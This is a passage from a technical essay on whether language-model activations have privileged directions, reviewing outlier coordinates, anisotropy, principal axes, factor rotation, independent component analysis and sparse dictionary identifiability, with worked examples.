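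If RMSNorm has no separate gain for each coordinate, a large component along (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) would shrink the rest of the vector as much as a large fourth coordinate would. The next weight matrix could then ignore that direction, just as a small gain suppresses a coordinate. Something like this seems to have happened in the shared-rotation model that Elhage and colleagues trained.

Adam and a separate gain for each coordinate can both break the rotational symmetry between directions. Gains may matter particularly in the models of Qiu and colleagues. Lowering one gain can silence a stored coordinate, whereas silencing an oblique direction requires coordinated changes to many weights.

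Neither explanation predicts which coordinate will become an outlier. Adam and random initialization don't depend on the order of the coordinates, so each coordinate should be equally likely to become one.

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three Pythia models with 410 million parameters that differed in their random seeds. They ranked the coordinates by size at the sink token, so their results concern massive activations. The top three were:

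- 357, 130 and 966 with the default seed
- 110, 345 and 27 with seed 1
- 424, 584 and 216 with seed 2

The top three coordinates do not overlap between runs, as would almost always happen if each run drew three of its 1,024 coordinates at random. Within a run, however, the top three are stable. In the default model, the final three ranked highest from about step 4,000 of 143,000. Their share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at the end.

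McClendon and colleagues also found evidence that Adam helps keep these coordinates large. Weight decay constantly shrinks the weights that write to them. The raw gradients were too weak to counteract this, but they were strong enough once Adam had divided them by their typical size. However, coordinates that later collapsed received about as much support as those that survived, so it remains unknown why some collapse and others don't.

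Training repeatedly puts large values on stored coordinates, so the set of axes is not arbitrary, but which axis gets them is a matter of chance in each run. Coordinate 357 in one model may have the same role as coordinate 110 in another. Finding such a match requires examining what the coordinates do, because their indices are unrelated to their roles.

### Two kinds of anisotropy

Researchers use "anisotropy" for two different properties. One is a high average *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two randomly chosen activation vectors:

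$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

An average near 0 means that the vectors point in all directions, and an average near 1 means that they lie in a narrow cone. The other property is that the vectors vary more along some directions than along others. The *covariance matrix* records this variation after subtracting the mean μ:

$$\Sigma=\mathbb{E}\big[(x-\mu)(x-\mu)^{\top}\big]$$

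Two clouds of four points show that either property can occur without the other:

| Activation vectors | Average cosine of two independent draws | Variances along the two axes |
|---|---|---|
| (11, 0), (9, 0), (10, 1), (10, −1) | 0.995 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| (5, 0), (−5, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 0 | 12.5 and 0.5 |

The first cloud is perfectly round but far from the origin. The second is centred on the origin but stretched.

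Early findings mixed outliers with anisotropy. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) recounts that in 2018 Mu and Viswanath found that word vectors share a large mean and a few dominant directions, which encode a word's frequency rather than its meaning. Removing both improved performance on other tasks. In 2019, Ethayarajh reported high cosines between the vectors of unrelated words in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel traced much of this to a few "rogue dimensions", a finding that *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) applies to models of speech. A single large coordinate can produce a high cosine. For example, (20, 1, 0) and (20, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.998, but they would be perpendicular without the first coordinate.

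More recent measurements suggest that a shared offset accounts for much of the effect. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged the vectors of each token type in GPT-2 and measured how far these averages lay from their common centre. The typical distance was about 0.8 times the centre's distance from the origin in the early and middle layers, and 0.3 times in the last layer. If the deviations from the centre pointed in unrelated directions, these ratios alone would produce cosines between the averages of about 1/(1 + 0.8²) = 0.61 and 1/(1 + 0.3²) = 0.92. Like the coordinate that always equals 50, a shared offset is the same for every token, so it can't distinguish one input from another. Subtracting the mean removes it, and *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) therefore also uses IsoScore,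 a measure that such shifts don't affect.

Researchers first treated anisotropy as a defect because it makes unrelated texts look similar. According to a review in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), later work found that some of the measures were unreliable and that a perfectly even spread can conflict with the clustering that classification needs. The attention mechanism, which some researchers consider the cause of anisotropy, can't be the whole explanation, since *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.9999 for the internal states of Mamba, a language model that doesn't use attention.

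Bernas and colleagues instead connect anisotropy to training. They extracted directions in the activations that captured concepts and found that the gradients were unusually strong along them. This suggests that training enlarges the activations along some meaningful directions, but it doesn't imply that every high-variance direction is meaningful.

### What variance can and can't select

Unequal variances do single out a set of directions. The *principal axes* are the perpendicular directions that one gets by first finding the direction of greatest variance, then the direction of greatest remaining variance, and so on. Take the French direction (0.6, 0.8) and the dog direction (0.8, −0.6) from the earlier examples. If their strengths are uncorrelated and have variances 4 and 1, the covariance matrix is

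$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}2.08&1.44\\1.44&2.92\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}=4\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The second equation shows that the French direction is a principal axis with variance 4. The other principal axis is the dog direction, so we can recover both features from the covariance matrix in this example. If both variances were 1, Σ would be the identity matrix and every direction would be a principal axis.

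The method worked because the features were perpendicular. Suppose instead that the French direction is (1, 0) and the dog direction is (0.6, 0.8), about 53 degrees away, and that both strengths have variance 1. Then

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}$$

The principal axes are now (0.89, 0.45), with variance 1.6, and (0.45, −0.89), with variance 0.4. The first is exactly halfway between French and dog, and the second is parallel to their difference. These are the conventionalist's sum and difference, and this time they are statistically privileged. But the features that generated the data are French and dog.

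In real models, a principal axis may also reflect just a token's position. If a coordinate is 8,000 at one token in a thousand and near 0 elsewhere, its variance is about 64,000, so the leading principal axis mostly separates that token from the rest. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that in models with very large activations, one or two directions could account for 50 to 90% of the variance, while other models needed hundreds. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found less extreme concentration, with the largest coordinate holding about 9% of the variance on average and between 1% and 17% in individual models.

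*Whitening* removes the differences in variance altogether. It subtracts the mean and multiplies by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix:

$$z=\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu),\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(z)=I$$

Every direction now has variance 1, and since QIQᵀ = I, this remains true after any rotation. The covariance no longer prefers any axes.

Whitening loses meaningful information in some parts of a network but not in others. In a residual stream with RMSNorm, whitening is generally not a symmetry, so the unequal variances reflect the network's computation. Between the values and the output matrix of an attention head, any invertible change of basis is a symmetry. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different principal axes there, and one of them can have equal variance in every direction, which leaves no distinguished axes.

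### Angles depend on the inner product

Cosines have the same limitation. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, classify common measurements by which changes of basis preserve them. Any invertible linear map preserves ranks and spans, but only rotations and changes of overall scale preserve cosines and leading principal axes. One example in the paper is KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding key vectors according to their cosine similarity. An attention head's keys can be rewritten without changing the model's output, so KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two equivalent models.

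To compute an angle, one needs an *inner product*, a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. The ordinary dot product is one choice, and any positive definite matrix M gives another, ⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀMb. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, argue that training doesn't select one. A model's final vector λ(x) and the vector γ(y) for each possible next token y affect the prediction only through their dot product:

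$$P(y\mid x)\propto e^{\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)}$$

Replacing γ with Aγ and λ with A⁻ᵀλ changes the angles between token vectors but leaves every probability unchanged, for the same reason that queries and keys can change basis together. This argument assumes that λ can take any form. If RMSNorm produces λ, the network can't produce A⁻ᵀλ for most choices of A, so the architecture restricts the geometry more than the formula suggests. This restriction makes the ordinary angles a property of the network, but they could still be unrelated to meaning.

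Park, Choe and Veitch therefore choose an inner product that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, such as English versus French and male versus female. Under further assumptions, this requirement leaves a family of inner products with d free parameters. They have no principle for choosing one, so they use the simplest, M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, which amounts to whitening the token vectors.

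The slanted French and dog directions show what such a choice does. With M = Σ⁻¹,

$$\Sigma^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.75\\-0.75&2.125\end{pmatrix},\qquad (1,\,0)\,\Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}=0.6-0.6=0$$

so the two directions are now perpendicular. The same matrix connects two things that people call "the French direction". To make a text more French, one adds (1, 0). To read how French it is without interference from dog, one takes the dot product with (1, −0.75), which is Σ⁻¹ times (1, 0) and about 37 degrees away from it. Park, Choe and Veitch prove a general version of this connection for their inner product, and they found support for it in Llama 2. *When Language Representations Interact* later applied the same geometry to 28 pairs of languages in three models and found the language concepts largely separable.

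But perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than they seem, because unrelated directions in high-dimensional spaces are nearly perpendicular anyway. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha and colleagues make this criticism of later work that used the same whitening on hierarchies of concepts, such as mammals and animals. They call its orthogonality results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

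The two-dimensional example has a related problem that doesn't depend on high dimension. Whitening makes the French and dog directions perpendicular and equal in length, so their sum and difference are perpendicular too, as with cat and car. The strengths along the sum and difference are also uncorrelated and have equal variances. Requiring uncorrelated features to be perpendicular therefore can't distinguish the two pairs, and only statistics beyond the covariance could distinguish them.

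## Can non-Gaussian statistics fix the directions?

We can't use the covariance of whitened activations to distinguish the French and dog directions from their sum and difference. Psychologists had the same problem nearly a century ago with *factor analysis*, which explains people's scores on many tests by a few hidden factors.

### The dispute over factor rotation

Suppose pupils take four tests, and each test depends on two uncorrelated factors to the degree given by its *loadings*. Here are two sets of loadings for the same tests:

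| Test | Verbal, mathematical | General, contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.71, 0.42 |
| Reading | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.71, 0.42 |
| Algebra | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.71, −0.42 |
| Geometry | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.71, −0.42 |

The correlation between two tests is the dot product of their loadings. For vocabulary and reading it is 0.68 in both columns, and for vocabulary and algebra it is 0.32 in both, because the columns differ only by a 45-degree rotation. Yet one column can be read as two separate abilities, and the other as a general intelligence that every test measures, plus a leaning towards words or numbers.

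In the 1930s, Louis Leon Thurstone proposed choosing the rotation with the most loadings at or near zero, which he called *simple structure*. He rotated the factors by hand, inspecting plots of each pair. If the points lay along two streaks through the origin, he drew the axes along them. If the points filled a circle evenly, no choice of axes convinced him. Thurstone was surprised that such a plausible idea met "a storm of protest from the statisticians", according to *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020).

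In 1958 Henry Kaiser turned the search into a formula, *varimax*. For the loadings ℓᵢⱼ of n tests on each factor j, it maximizes

$$V=\sum_j\left[\frac1n\sum_i \ell_{ij}^4-\Big(\frac1n\sum_i \ell_{ij}^2\Big)^2\right]$$

V is the variance of each factor's squared loadings, summed over the factors. It is large when each factor has some big loadings and some tiny ones. In the example, V is 0.18 for the two abilities and 0 for the general factor and its contrast, and no rotation gives a higher value than the two abilities.

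But a formula for choosing axes doesn't show that the chosen axes mean anything. Anderson and Rubin proved in 1956 that if the factors are Gaussian, every rotation fits the data equally well. In 2009 the statistician Cosma Shalizi asked of such factors, "how on Earth can we interpret them?" Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known version of this complaint in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), where he accused psychologists of *reification*, treating a mathematical abstraction as a thing in the head. General intelligence dominates under one rotation and disappears under another, so he thought its prominence was no evidence that it exists. He held that Thurstone made the same mistake with the separate abilities.

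### Why Gaussian sources hide the rotation

Factor analysis without measurement noise and the decomposition of activation vectors share one equation:

$$x=As$$

Here x is the activation vector with the mean subtracted, the columns of the *mixing matrix* A are the feature directions, and the entries of s, called *sources*, are the strengths. For now, we assume there are as many sources as dimensions and A is invertible. If the sources are uncorrelated and have variance 1, whitening reduces the unknown part of A to a rotation.

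*Independent component analysis* (ICA) tries to find this rotation by requiring the sources to be independent, so that knowing one tells us nothing about the others. For Gaussian sources this requirement achieves nothing. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain why with the joint density of d such sources:

$$p(s)=\frac{1}{(2\pi)^{d/2}}\,e^{-\lVert s\rVert^2/2}$$

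The joint density of independent, zero-mean Gaussian sources s with equal variance depends only on the length of s, so rotating the sources leaves the density unchanged and the rotated sources are also independent. A Gaussian with mean zero is completely described by its covariance matrix, which has three distinct numbers in two dimensions. The mixing matrix A has four, so the covariance leaves one degree of freedom undetermined, which is the rotation angle.

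When the sources aren't Gaussian, requiring independent coordinates can determine the axes even if the covariance matrix doesn't. Hyvärinen (2013), in *Independent component analysis*, gives the example of data that fall on four points, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with equal probability. The two coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, because if one is 1 the other must be 0. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the points become (±0.71, ±0.71), and the coordinates are independent because all four combinations of signs are equally likely. The covariance matrix is the same for both pairs of axes, but only the second pair gives independent coordinates.

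### Comon's theorem

Comon stated the general result in *Independent component analysis, A new concept?* (1994). If the sources are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, the distribution of x determines A up to the order, sign and scale of its columns. The scale is undetermined because doubling a source and halving its column leaves x unchanged.

The theorem follows from one that Darmois and Skitovich proved in the 1950s. They showed that if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both sums must be Gaussian.

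Comon's theorem follows from this. Suppose two analysts decompose the same whitened data into independent sources, s and s′. Both are rotations of the same data, so s′ = Ms for some orthogonal matrix M. If a source sⱼ contributed to two entries of s′, those entries would be independent sums that share sⱼ, so sⱼ would have to be Gaussian. Each non-Gaussian source therefore contributes to exactly one entry of s′, and its column of M has a single nonzero entry, which is 1 or −1. If one source is Gaussian, the nonzero entries of the other columns occupy all rows but one. The Gaussian source's column is perpendicular to those columns, so its only nonzero entry is in the remaining row. With at most one Gaussian source, then, the two analysts have found the same sources, apart from order and sign. With several, the non-Gaussian sources are still determined up to order and sign, and the Gaussian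 ones are determined only up to a rotation among themselves.

The conventionalist's argument from decomposition seemed to rule out this kind of result. Infinitely many other decompositions still rebuild the data exactly, but if the theorem's conditions hold, almost none of them has independent sources. The sources also don't depend on the coordinates of x, because replacing x with Mx for an invertible M only changes the mixing matrix from A to MA. So ICA could determine the strengths of features even among the values of an attention head, where the angles between directions are arbitrary.

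### How kurtosis finds the axes

Suppose independent sources are each active 5% of the time, with a random sign. For a variance of 1, the active value must be ±√20, or about ±4.47. Its fourth power is 400, so each source's kurtosis, the average fourth power, is 0.05 × 400 = 20, which is 17 more than a Gaussian's.

Now look along a direction that mixes several such sources with the weights aⱼ, whose squares add up to 1. As Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, calculate, the excess kurtosis of the mix is that of a single source times the sum of the fourth powers of the weights:

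$$\text{excess}_{\text{mix}}=\text{excess}_{\text{source}}\times\sum_j a_j^4$$

| Direction | Weights | Sum of fourth powers | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| Equal mix of two | 0.71 each | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| Equal mix of a hundred | 0.1 each | 0.01 | 0.17 |

The sum of fourth powers is 1 only if one weight is ±1 and the rest are zero, so the directions of greatest kurtosis are the axes of the sources. The table also illustrates the central limit theorem, by which sums of many independent variables tend towards a Gaussian. A mix of a hundred very spiky sources is hard to tell from a Gaussian.

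The same calculation distinguishes the French and dog directions from their sum and difference. If the two properties occur independently, each in 1% of texts and always with the same strength, the excess kurtosis is about 95 along the whitened French and dog directions and about 47.5 along their sum and difference.

Maximizing kurtosis can find the wrong axes. In Hyvärinen's four-point example, the kurtosis is 1 along the independent axes and 2 along the other pair. ICA algorithms look for departures from a Gaussian whether the tails are heavier or lighter. They also tend to use measures that grow more slowly than the fourth power, which a few extreme values can dominate.

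### What varimax estimates

Varimax also uses fourth powers, and Rohe and Zeng saw that this lets it estimate hidden factors. They apply Kaiser's formula to the factors' strengths across people or documents, after whitening. The second term of the formula is then the same for every rotation, so varimax maximizes the total kurtosis. They prove that if the factors are independent and each has a kurtosis above 3, the rotation that maximizes the formula with unlimited data recovers the factors up to order and sign.

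This also explains why looking for zeros worked. Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable that equals zero more than five-sixths of the time (but not always) has a kurtosis above 3. Thurstone's streaks were signs of non-Gaussian factors. Gaussian factors produce the evenly filled circle that left him unconvinced. When Rohe and Zeng recorded which of 102,660 words occurred in each of 300,000 *New York Times* articles, plots of the principal components showed streaks at an angle to the axes, and varimax rotated the axes to line up with them.

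Anderson and Rubin's proof holds, but only for Gaussian factors. Non-Gaussian statistics therefore offer a limited reply to Gould. If a mental test measures independent, non-Gaussian abilities, the choice among rotations isn't arbitrary. That doesn't show that the abilities are independent, or that a statistically unique factor corresponds to anything in the brain.

Finding the rotation also takes a lot of data. Han and Zhang prove that to recover k factors of moderate kurtosis, varimax needs a number of samples that grows roughly as k². With far fewer, it almost certainly fails, because an axis can get high kurtosis by pointing at a single sample. A typical whitened vector in k dimensions has length √k, so an axis pointing straight at it has a value of √k there, which adds about k²/n to the kurtosis over n samples. If n is much smaller than k², such axes have higher kurtosis than the real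 factors.

### When the sources are dependent

Features of text are rarely independent. For example, a text in French is more likely than others to mention Paris. Some ICA algorithms whiten the data and then only rotate it, so the components they return are always uncorrelated. If the strengths of the French and Paris features are correlated, these algorithms can't recover both, however much data they get.

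The components that ICA finds can be uncorrelated but still dependent, and this dependence partly reflects their meaning. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, measured it in 300-dimensional word embeddings. For each pair of components, they averaged the product of the squared values, E(Sᵢ²Sⱼ²), which is 1 if the components are independent. The average was 1.93 for a food component (its top words include "dishes" and "sauce") paired with a beer component, and 0.99 for the same food component paired with one for statesmen and astronomers. They also asked GPT-4o mini which of two components was closer in meaning to a third. It chose the one with the strongest dependence on the third 69% of the time, and one with weak dependence 27% of the time.

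*Beyond independent component analysis* (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025) replaces independence with a weaker condition, *pairwise mean independence*, under which knowing one source must not change the expected value of another, though it may change its spread. Two sources that become more variable at the same time can satisfy this. The directions are then still determined in general, but it is no longer enough for the sources to be non-Gaussian. With fourth-order statistics, for instance, no two sources may have the same kurtosis. If even one source's expected value depends on another source, statistics of any single order above the second generally no longer determine the directions.

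Word embeddings probably don't meet even this weaker condition. Oyama and colleagues found that words such as "ribose" have large values on both a component for DNA and one for acids. If a high value on one component makes a high value on the other more likely, the other component's expected value changes too.

Sources can also be dependent in a way that makes all directions statistically alike. Suppose activation vectors are Gaussian, except that 1% of them, chosen at random, are ten times as long. The kurtosis is then about 77 along every direction. *Non-Independent Components Analysis* (2022) describes the general case, in which each vector is a random direction multiplied by a random length. So high kurtosis along a direction is a sign that the direction is special only if it is higher than along other directions.

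One can also give up on the distribution of the sources and make assumptions about the mixing matrix. Ng, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *On the Identifiability of Sparse ICA without Assuming Non-Gaussianity*, look for the matrix with the fewest nonzero entries that reproduces the covariance. Rotating a sparse matrix usually fills in its zeros, so this can work even if all the sources are Gaussian. Among other conditions, any two sources must differ in more than one of the coordinates they affect. Otherwise there can be ties, as with these two matrices:

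$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0.71&0.71\\0&1.41\end{pmatrix}$$

Both have one zero and both give the covariance matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2).

Choosing the sparsest mixing matrix makes sense only if the coordinates are already special. They are for mental tests, where each coordinate is the score on an actual test, and perhaps for neurons. In the residual stream, rotating the whole network would change which mixing matrix is sparsest, so the result would depend on the arbitrary basis used to store the vectors.

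### Nonlinear mixtures

Everything so far assumes that activations are a weighted sum of feature directions. If they are instead some unknown smooth, invertible function of the sources, x = f(s), then independence no longer determines the sources, whatever their distributions.

Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a construction that Darmois published in 1952. Applied to people's heights and weights, it replaces each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. At every height this percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 100, so it is independent of height, and height and percentile together still determine the weight. The construction could equally start from weight and use the percentile of height among people of the same weight, or start from any smooth mixture of the two. Each choice yields a pair of independent components, and the data give no reason to prefer one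 pair over another.

The sources become identifiable again if the data form a time series in which each source depends sufficiently on its own past, or if the sources' distributions change enough between known segments. Each source is then determined up to its own rescaling, which may be nonlinear. Without such extra information, the case for fixed directions depends on the linear representation hypothesis.

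### Independent components of embeddings

If word embeddings trained on different languages contain similar sources, ICA should find similar components in each, even though the coordinates of the embeddings are unrelated. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, tested this with 50,000 words in each of seven languages, including English, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. They ran ICA on each language separately and used translations only afterwards, to match the components. Components for first names, country names, plants, meals, and ships and the sea appeared in all seven languages. Principal components, paired in the same way, matched much less closely. They also found matching components between word embeddings and BERT, an early transformer, and between several image models.

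Each word has large values on only a few of these axes. In English, "ferrari" has large values on the axes for cars and Italian things, and "kurosawa" on those for film and Japanese things.

The recurrence is good evidence that the axes don't come from the random starting weights or the stored coordinates. It is weaker evidence about how models represent meaning, because the languages describe much the same world and the components may reflect which words people use together. ICA starts from a random guess and can settle on a poor solution, so Hyvärinen recommends testing whether components recur before interpreting them. *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA* (2024) applies such a test by repeating the analysis within each language before comparing languages.

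### Independent components of language models

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) extended ICA from embeddings to the residual streams of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, using a million activation vectors per layer. On GPT-2's raw activations, the standard algorithm converged in only 2 of 12 layers. Scaling every vector to length 1 raised this to 8, and accepting layers in which 95% of the components had converged raised it to 10. For the layers that still failed, they reduced the number of components. The scaling removes large differences in length that could otherwise make every direction look heavy-tailed. RMSNorm removes the same differences from each layer's input.

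Random directions in the scaled activations were close to Gaussian. SAE directions had clearly higher kurtosis, and ICA components had the highest. ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions, so its high kurtosis is expected. The SAE result is more informative because SAEs were not trained to produce heavy tails.

A sample of a million is rather small for some of these models. By the calculation above, an axis that merely points at one typical sample has an excess kurtosis of about 0.6 in GPT-2 (768 dimensions) and about 5 in Gemma (2,304 dimensions). Four GPT-2 components that Liu and Han describe in detail have values from 23 to 298, far above 0.6, but weaker components in the larger models could be due to chance.

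To see whether people could interpret the components, an annotator examined 50 from each of the three models. The annotator labeled 142 of the 150 and was highly confident about 127. For each of those 127, a second expert wrote new sentences that should or should not activate the component, and found 121 labels supported and 6 partly supported. One component scored about −22 on "after" in "I went outside to play after I finished my homework", but only −1 on "when" in its place. These tests are stricter than looking for a theme in the top examples, which can make even random directions seem meaningful. But they covered only ICA components, so they don't show how many random directions would have passed.

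Searching for heavy tails may also favour features that depend on little context. Liu and Han measured how many preceding tokens the model needs before each component responds. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need fewer, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. A direction for a particular word is therefore easier to find this way than one for the genre of a document.

ICA and SAEs agree only in part, although they ought to agree if the statistics picked out one set of directions. Liu and Han found the SAE direction nearest to each labelled ICA component. In the middle of the range, the cosine was between 0.42 and 0.44, an angle of about 64 degrees. That is well above chance, since the nearest of 32,000 random directions in GPT-2 would typically have a cosine of about 0.15, but it is still far from a match. Some components had no counterpart. An SAE can have many more directions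 than dimensions, while ICA returns at most one per dimension, so both methods could find real structure and still disagree.

### Changing the texts

The investigator chooses the texts that ICA analyzes. If the sources were independent, changing how often each one occurs would not change the directions, but it could make them harder to find. Suppose a property has the same strength whenever it occurs. If it occurs in 1% of texts, its excess kurtosis is 95. At about 21%, the excess is zero, so a method that relies on kurtosis alone can't distinguish the property from a Gaussian. At 50%, the excess is −2, and maximizing kurtosis would move the estimate away from the property's direction.

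When sources are dependent, the directions ICA finds can change from one dataset to another. Food and beer appear together more often in restaurant reviews than in medical papers, so components fitted to be uncorrelated in one collection may be correlated in the other. Liu and Han see this as an opportunity and suggest rerunning ICA, which takes little compute, to find directions specific to a task or dataset. Such directions are statistically privileged in that dataset, but they are also analyst-relative because they depend on the analyst's choice of data.

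### Does the network use these directions?

Comon's theorem concerns only the distribution of the activations, not the weights the next layer applies to them. If the French and dog features are independent and rare, ICA returns their two directions whether the neurons in the next layer respond to French and dog or to their sum and difference, because the activations are identical in both cases.

Finding out what the network uses requires intervening on it. Liu and Han removed the few components most associated with a topic, such as world news, and measured how much this disturbed a probe for that topic compared with probes for other topics. When they removed a small or medium number, ICA components were more selective than SAE directions. When they removed many, SAE directions were as selective, and sometimes more so. Because Liu and Han trained the probes themselves, the test shows that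 information about a topic is concentrated in a few components, but not that the model relies on them. They leave steering the model's behaviour with ICA directions to future work.

A more direct test is to change one component at a time, record how the model's next-token predictions change, and then repeat this after rotating the components among themselves in the whitened space. The rotated components would have the same covariance and span the same space, but would be less independent and less heavy-tailed. If changing the original components affected the predictions more narrowly than changing the rotated ones, the statistical axes would also be functionally privileged.

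## Does sparsity fix the directions when features outnumber dimensions?

The forms of ICA described so far find at most one direction per dimension, so they can't find all the features of a network that uses superposition. Sparsity offers another way. Suppose that the activation vectors lie in a plane, and that each of them falls on one of three lines through the origin, along the directions

$$d_1=(0,\,1),\qquad d_2=(0.87,\,-0.5),\qquad d_3=(-0.87,\,-0.5)$$

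Suppose every data vector lies on one of three lines through the origin of a plane. A basis of the plane has only two directions, so it can cover two of the lines with a single nonzero coordinate per vector, but nonzero vectors on the third line then need both coordinates. A dictionary with one direction along each line needs at most one nonzero strength per vector. If each line contains at least one nonzero data vector, this is the only dictionary of three directions that can do so, up to order, sign and length. Rotating the plane rotates the lines and the dictionary together.

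This depends on each vector having only one active feature. If two of the three features are usually active, the vectors spread over the whole plane, leaving no lines to find. Any two independent directions can then describe every vector with two strengths.

### When a sparse code is unique

An easier problem is to find the strengths f in h = Df when we already know the dictionary D. Whether sparsity determines f depends on the *spark* of D, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that one is a linear combination of the others. The three directions above have a spark of 3, because no two are parallel but all three add up to zero.

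Suppose that two sets of strengths, f and f′, produce the same vector, and that neither has more than k nonzero entries. Then D(f − f′) = 0, and f − f′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. If f and f′ differed, some set of at most 2k directions would be dependent. The strengths are therefore unique whenever

$$\text{spark}(D)>2k$$

*The Sparsity Gap* (2010) credits this use of the spark to Donoho and Elad. In the three-line example, the condition holds for k = 1 but not for k = 2. With the dictionary (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), two different pairs of active features can produce the same vector. For example, (2, 1) is 2 times the first direction plus 1 times the second, but it is also 1 times the first plus 1.41 times the third.

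In d dimensions, any d + 1 directions are dependent, so the condition can hold only if at most d/2 features are active at once. Random directions reach this limit, but computing the spark of a given large dictionary is impractical. The angles between directions give a cruder guarantee. If the directions have length 1 and no two have a dot product larger than μ in absolute value, any n of them are independent as long as (n − 1)μ < 1. With μ = 0.1, any ten directions are independent, so codes with up to five active features are unique. This guarantee covers the worst case, but *The Sparsity Gap* shows that if the active directions are chosen at random, a code is unlikely to have an equally sparse alternative even when the number of active features is nearly proportional to the dimension.

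### Finding the dictionary as well

Nobody knows the true dictionary D for a trained network, but Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the spark condition is still sufficient if there is enough data. Suppose D has m directions, its spark is greater than 2k, and every combination of k directions occurs in enough activation vectors. Then any dictionary of m directions that rebuilds the data exactly, with at most k active directions per vector, matches D apart from the order and scale of its directions. The theorem assumes the spark condition only for D.

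For k = 1, their proof is the argument about the three lines. For k = 2, the vectors lie on planes, each spanned by two feature directions. Two planes that share a feature direction meet only along that direction, so intersecting the planes recovers the directions.

The number of combinations grows quickly with k. Hillar and Sommer show that k + 1 random vectors for each combination are enough. With 4,096 directions, that is about 25 million vectors for k = 2 and 46 billion for k = 3, already more than the 8 billion that Bricken and colleagues used to train their SAEs. But that many vectors may not be necessary. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that a number of combinations that grows only polynomially is enough. Its guarantees also allow for noise and for an overestimate of the dictionary's size, and they cover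 some directions even in dictionaries that fail the spark condition.

Hillar and Sommer also describe an experiment in which sparse coding of small patches of natural images finds short, oriented stripes. Multiplying the patches first by a random matrix that halves the number of coordinates makes the learned directions look like noise. But the features' strengths stay practically the same, and correlating them with the original patches recovers the stripes. Sparse coding can thus recover features even after a much more drastic scrambling of the coordinates than a rotation.

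### Independence instead of sparsity

Comon's theorem about independent sources has a counterpart for dictionaries larger than a basis. If the sources are independent and none is Gaussian, the distribution of the activation vectors determines all the directions, however many there are, provided that no two are parallel. It doesn't determine all of them if two or more sources are Gaussian. Wang and Seigal (2026) settled the remaining case, a single Gaussian source, in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*. For typical directions in d dimensions, the distribution then determines all of them if there are at most d(d − 1)/2 sources, which is 294,528 for d = 768, but not if there are many more.

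They give an example in the plane with two non-Gaussian sources, along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a Gaussian source along (1, 1). Moving the Gaussian source to (1, 2) can produce exactly the same distribution, because a non-Gaussian source can include some Gaussian noise and still be non-Gaussian. The directions of the two non-Gaussian sources don't change.

Knowing the directions isn't enough to find the features' strengths in a particular text. With three features in a plane, there are three unknown strengths but only two equations, so infinitely many solutions fit. Sparsity can remove this ambiguity by requiring most of the strengths to be zero. Hillar and Sommer's theorem doesn't require the features to be independent. For example, French and Paris may occur together more often than chance would predict, as long as the other combinations also occur.

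### A theory of atomic features

In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, developed these ideas into a theory of language models. Its single postulate is a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis. For every text x, the model's vector is exactly

$$h(x)=A\,z(x)$$

The columns of A are M directions of length 1, the *atoms*, and z(x) lists their strengths, of which at most K are positive and the rest are zero. The atoms must also satisfy

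$$\lVert Av\rVert\ge\gamma\lVert v\rVert\quad\text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ nonzero entries}$$

for some fixed γ > 0. The spark condition says only that Av isn't zero. This stronger condition keeps it away from zero, so that a little noise can't make two very different codes look alike.

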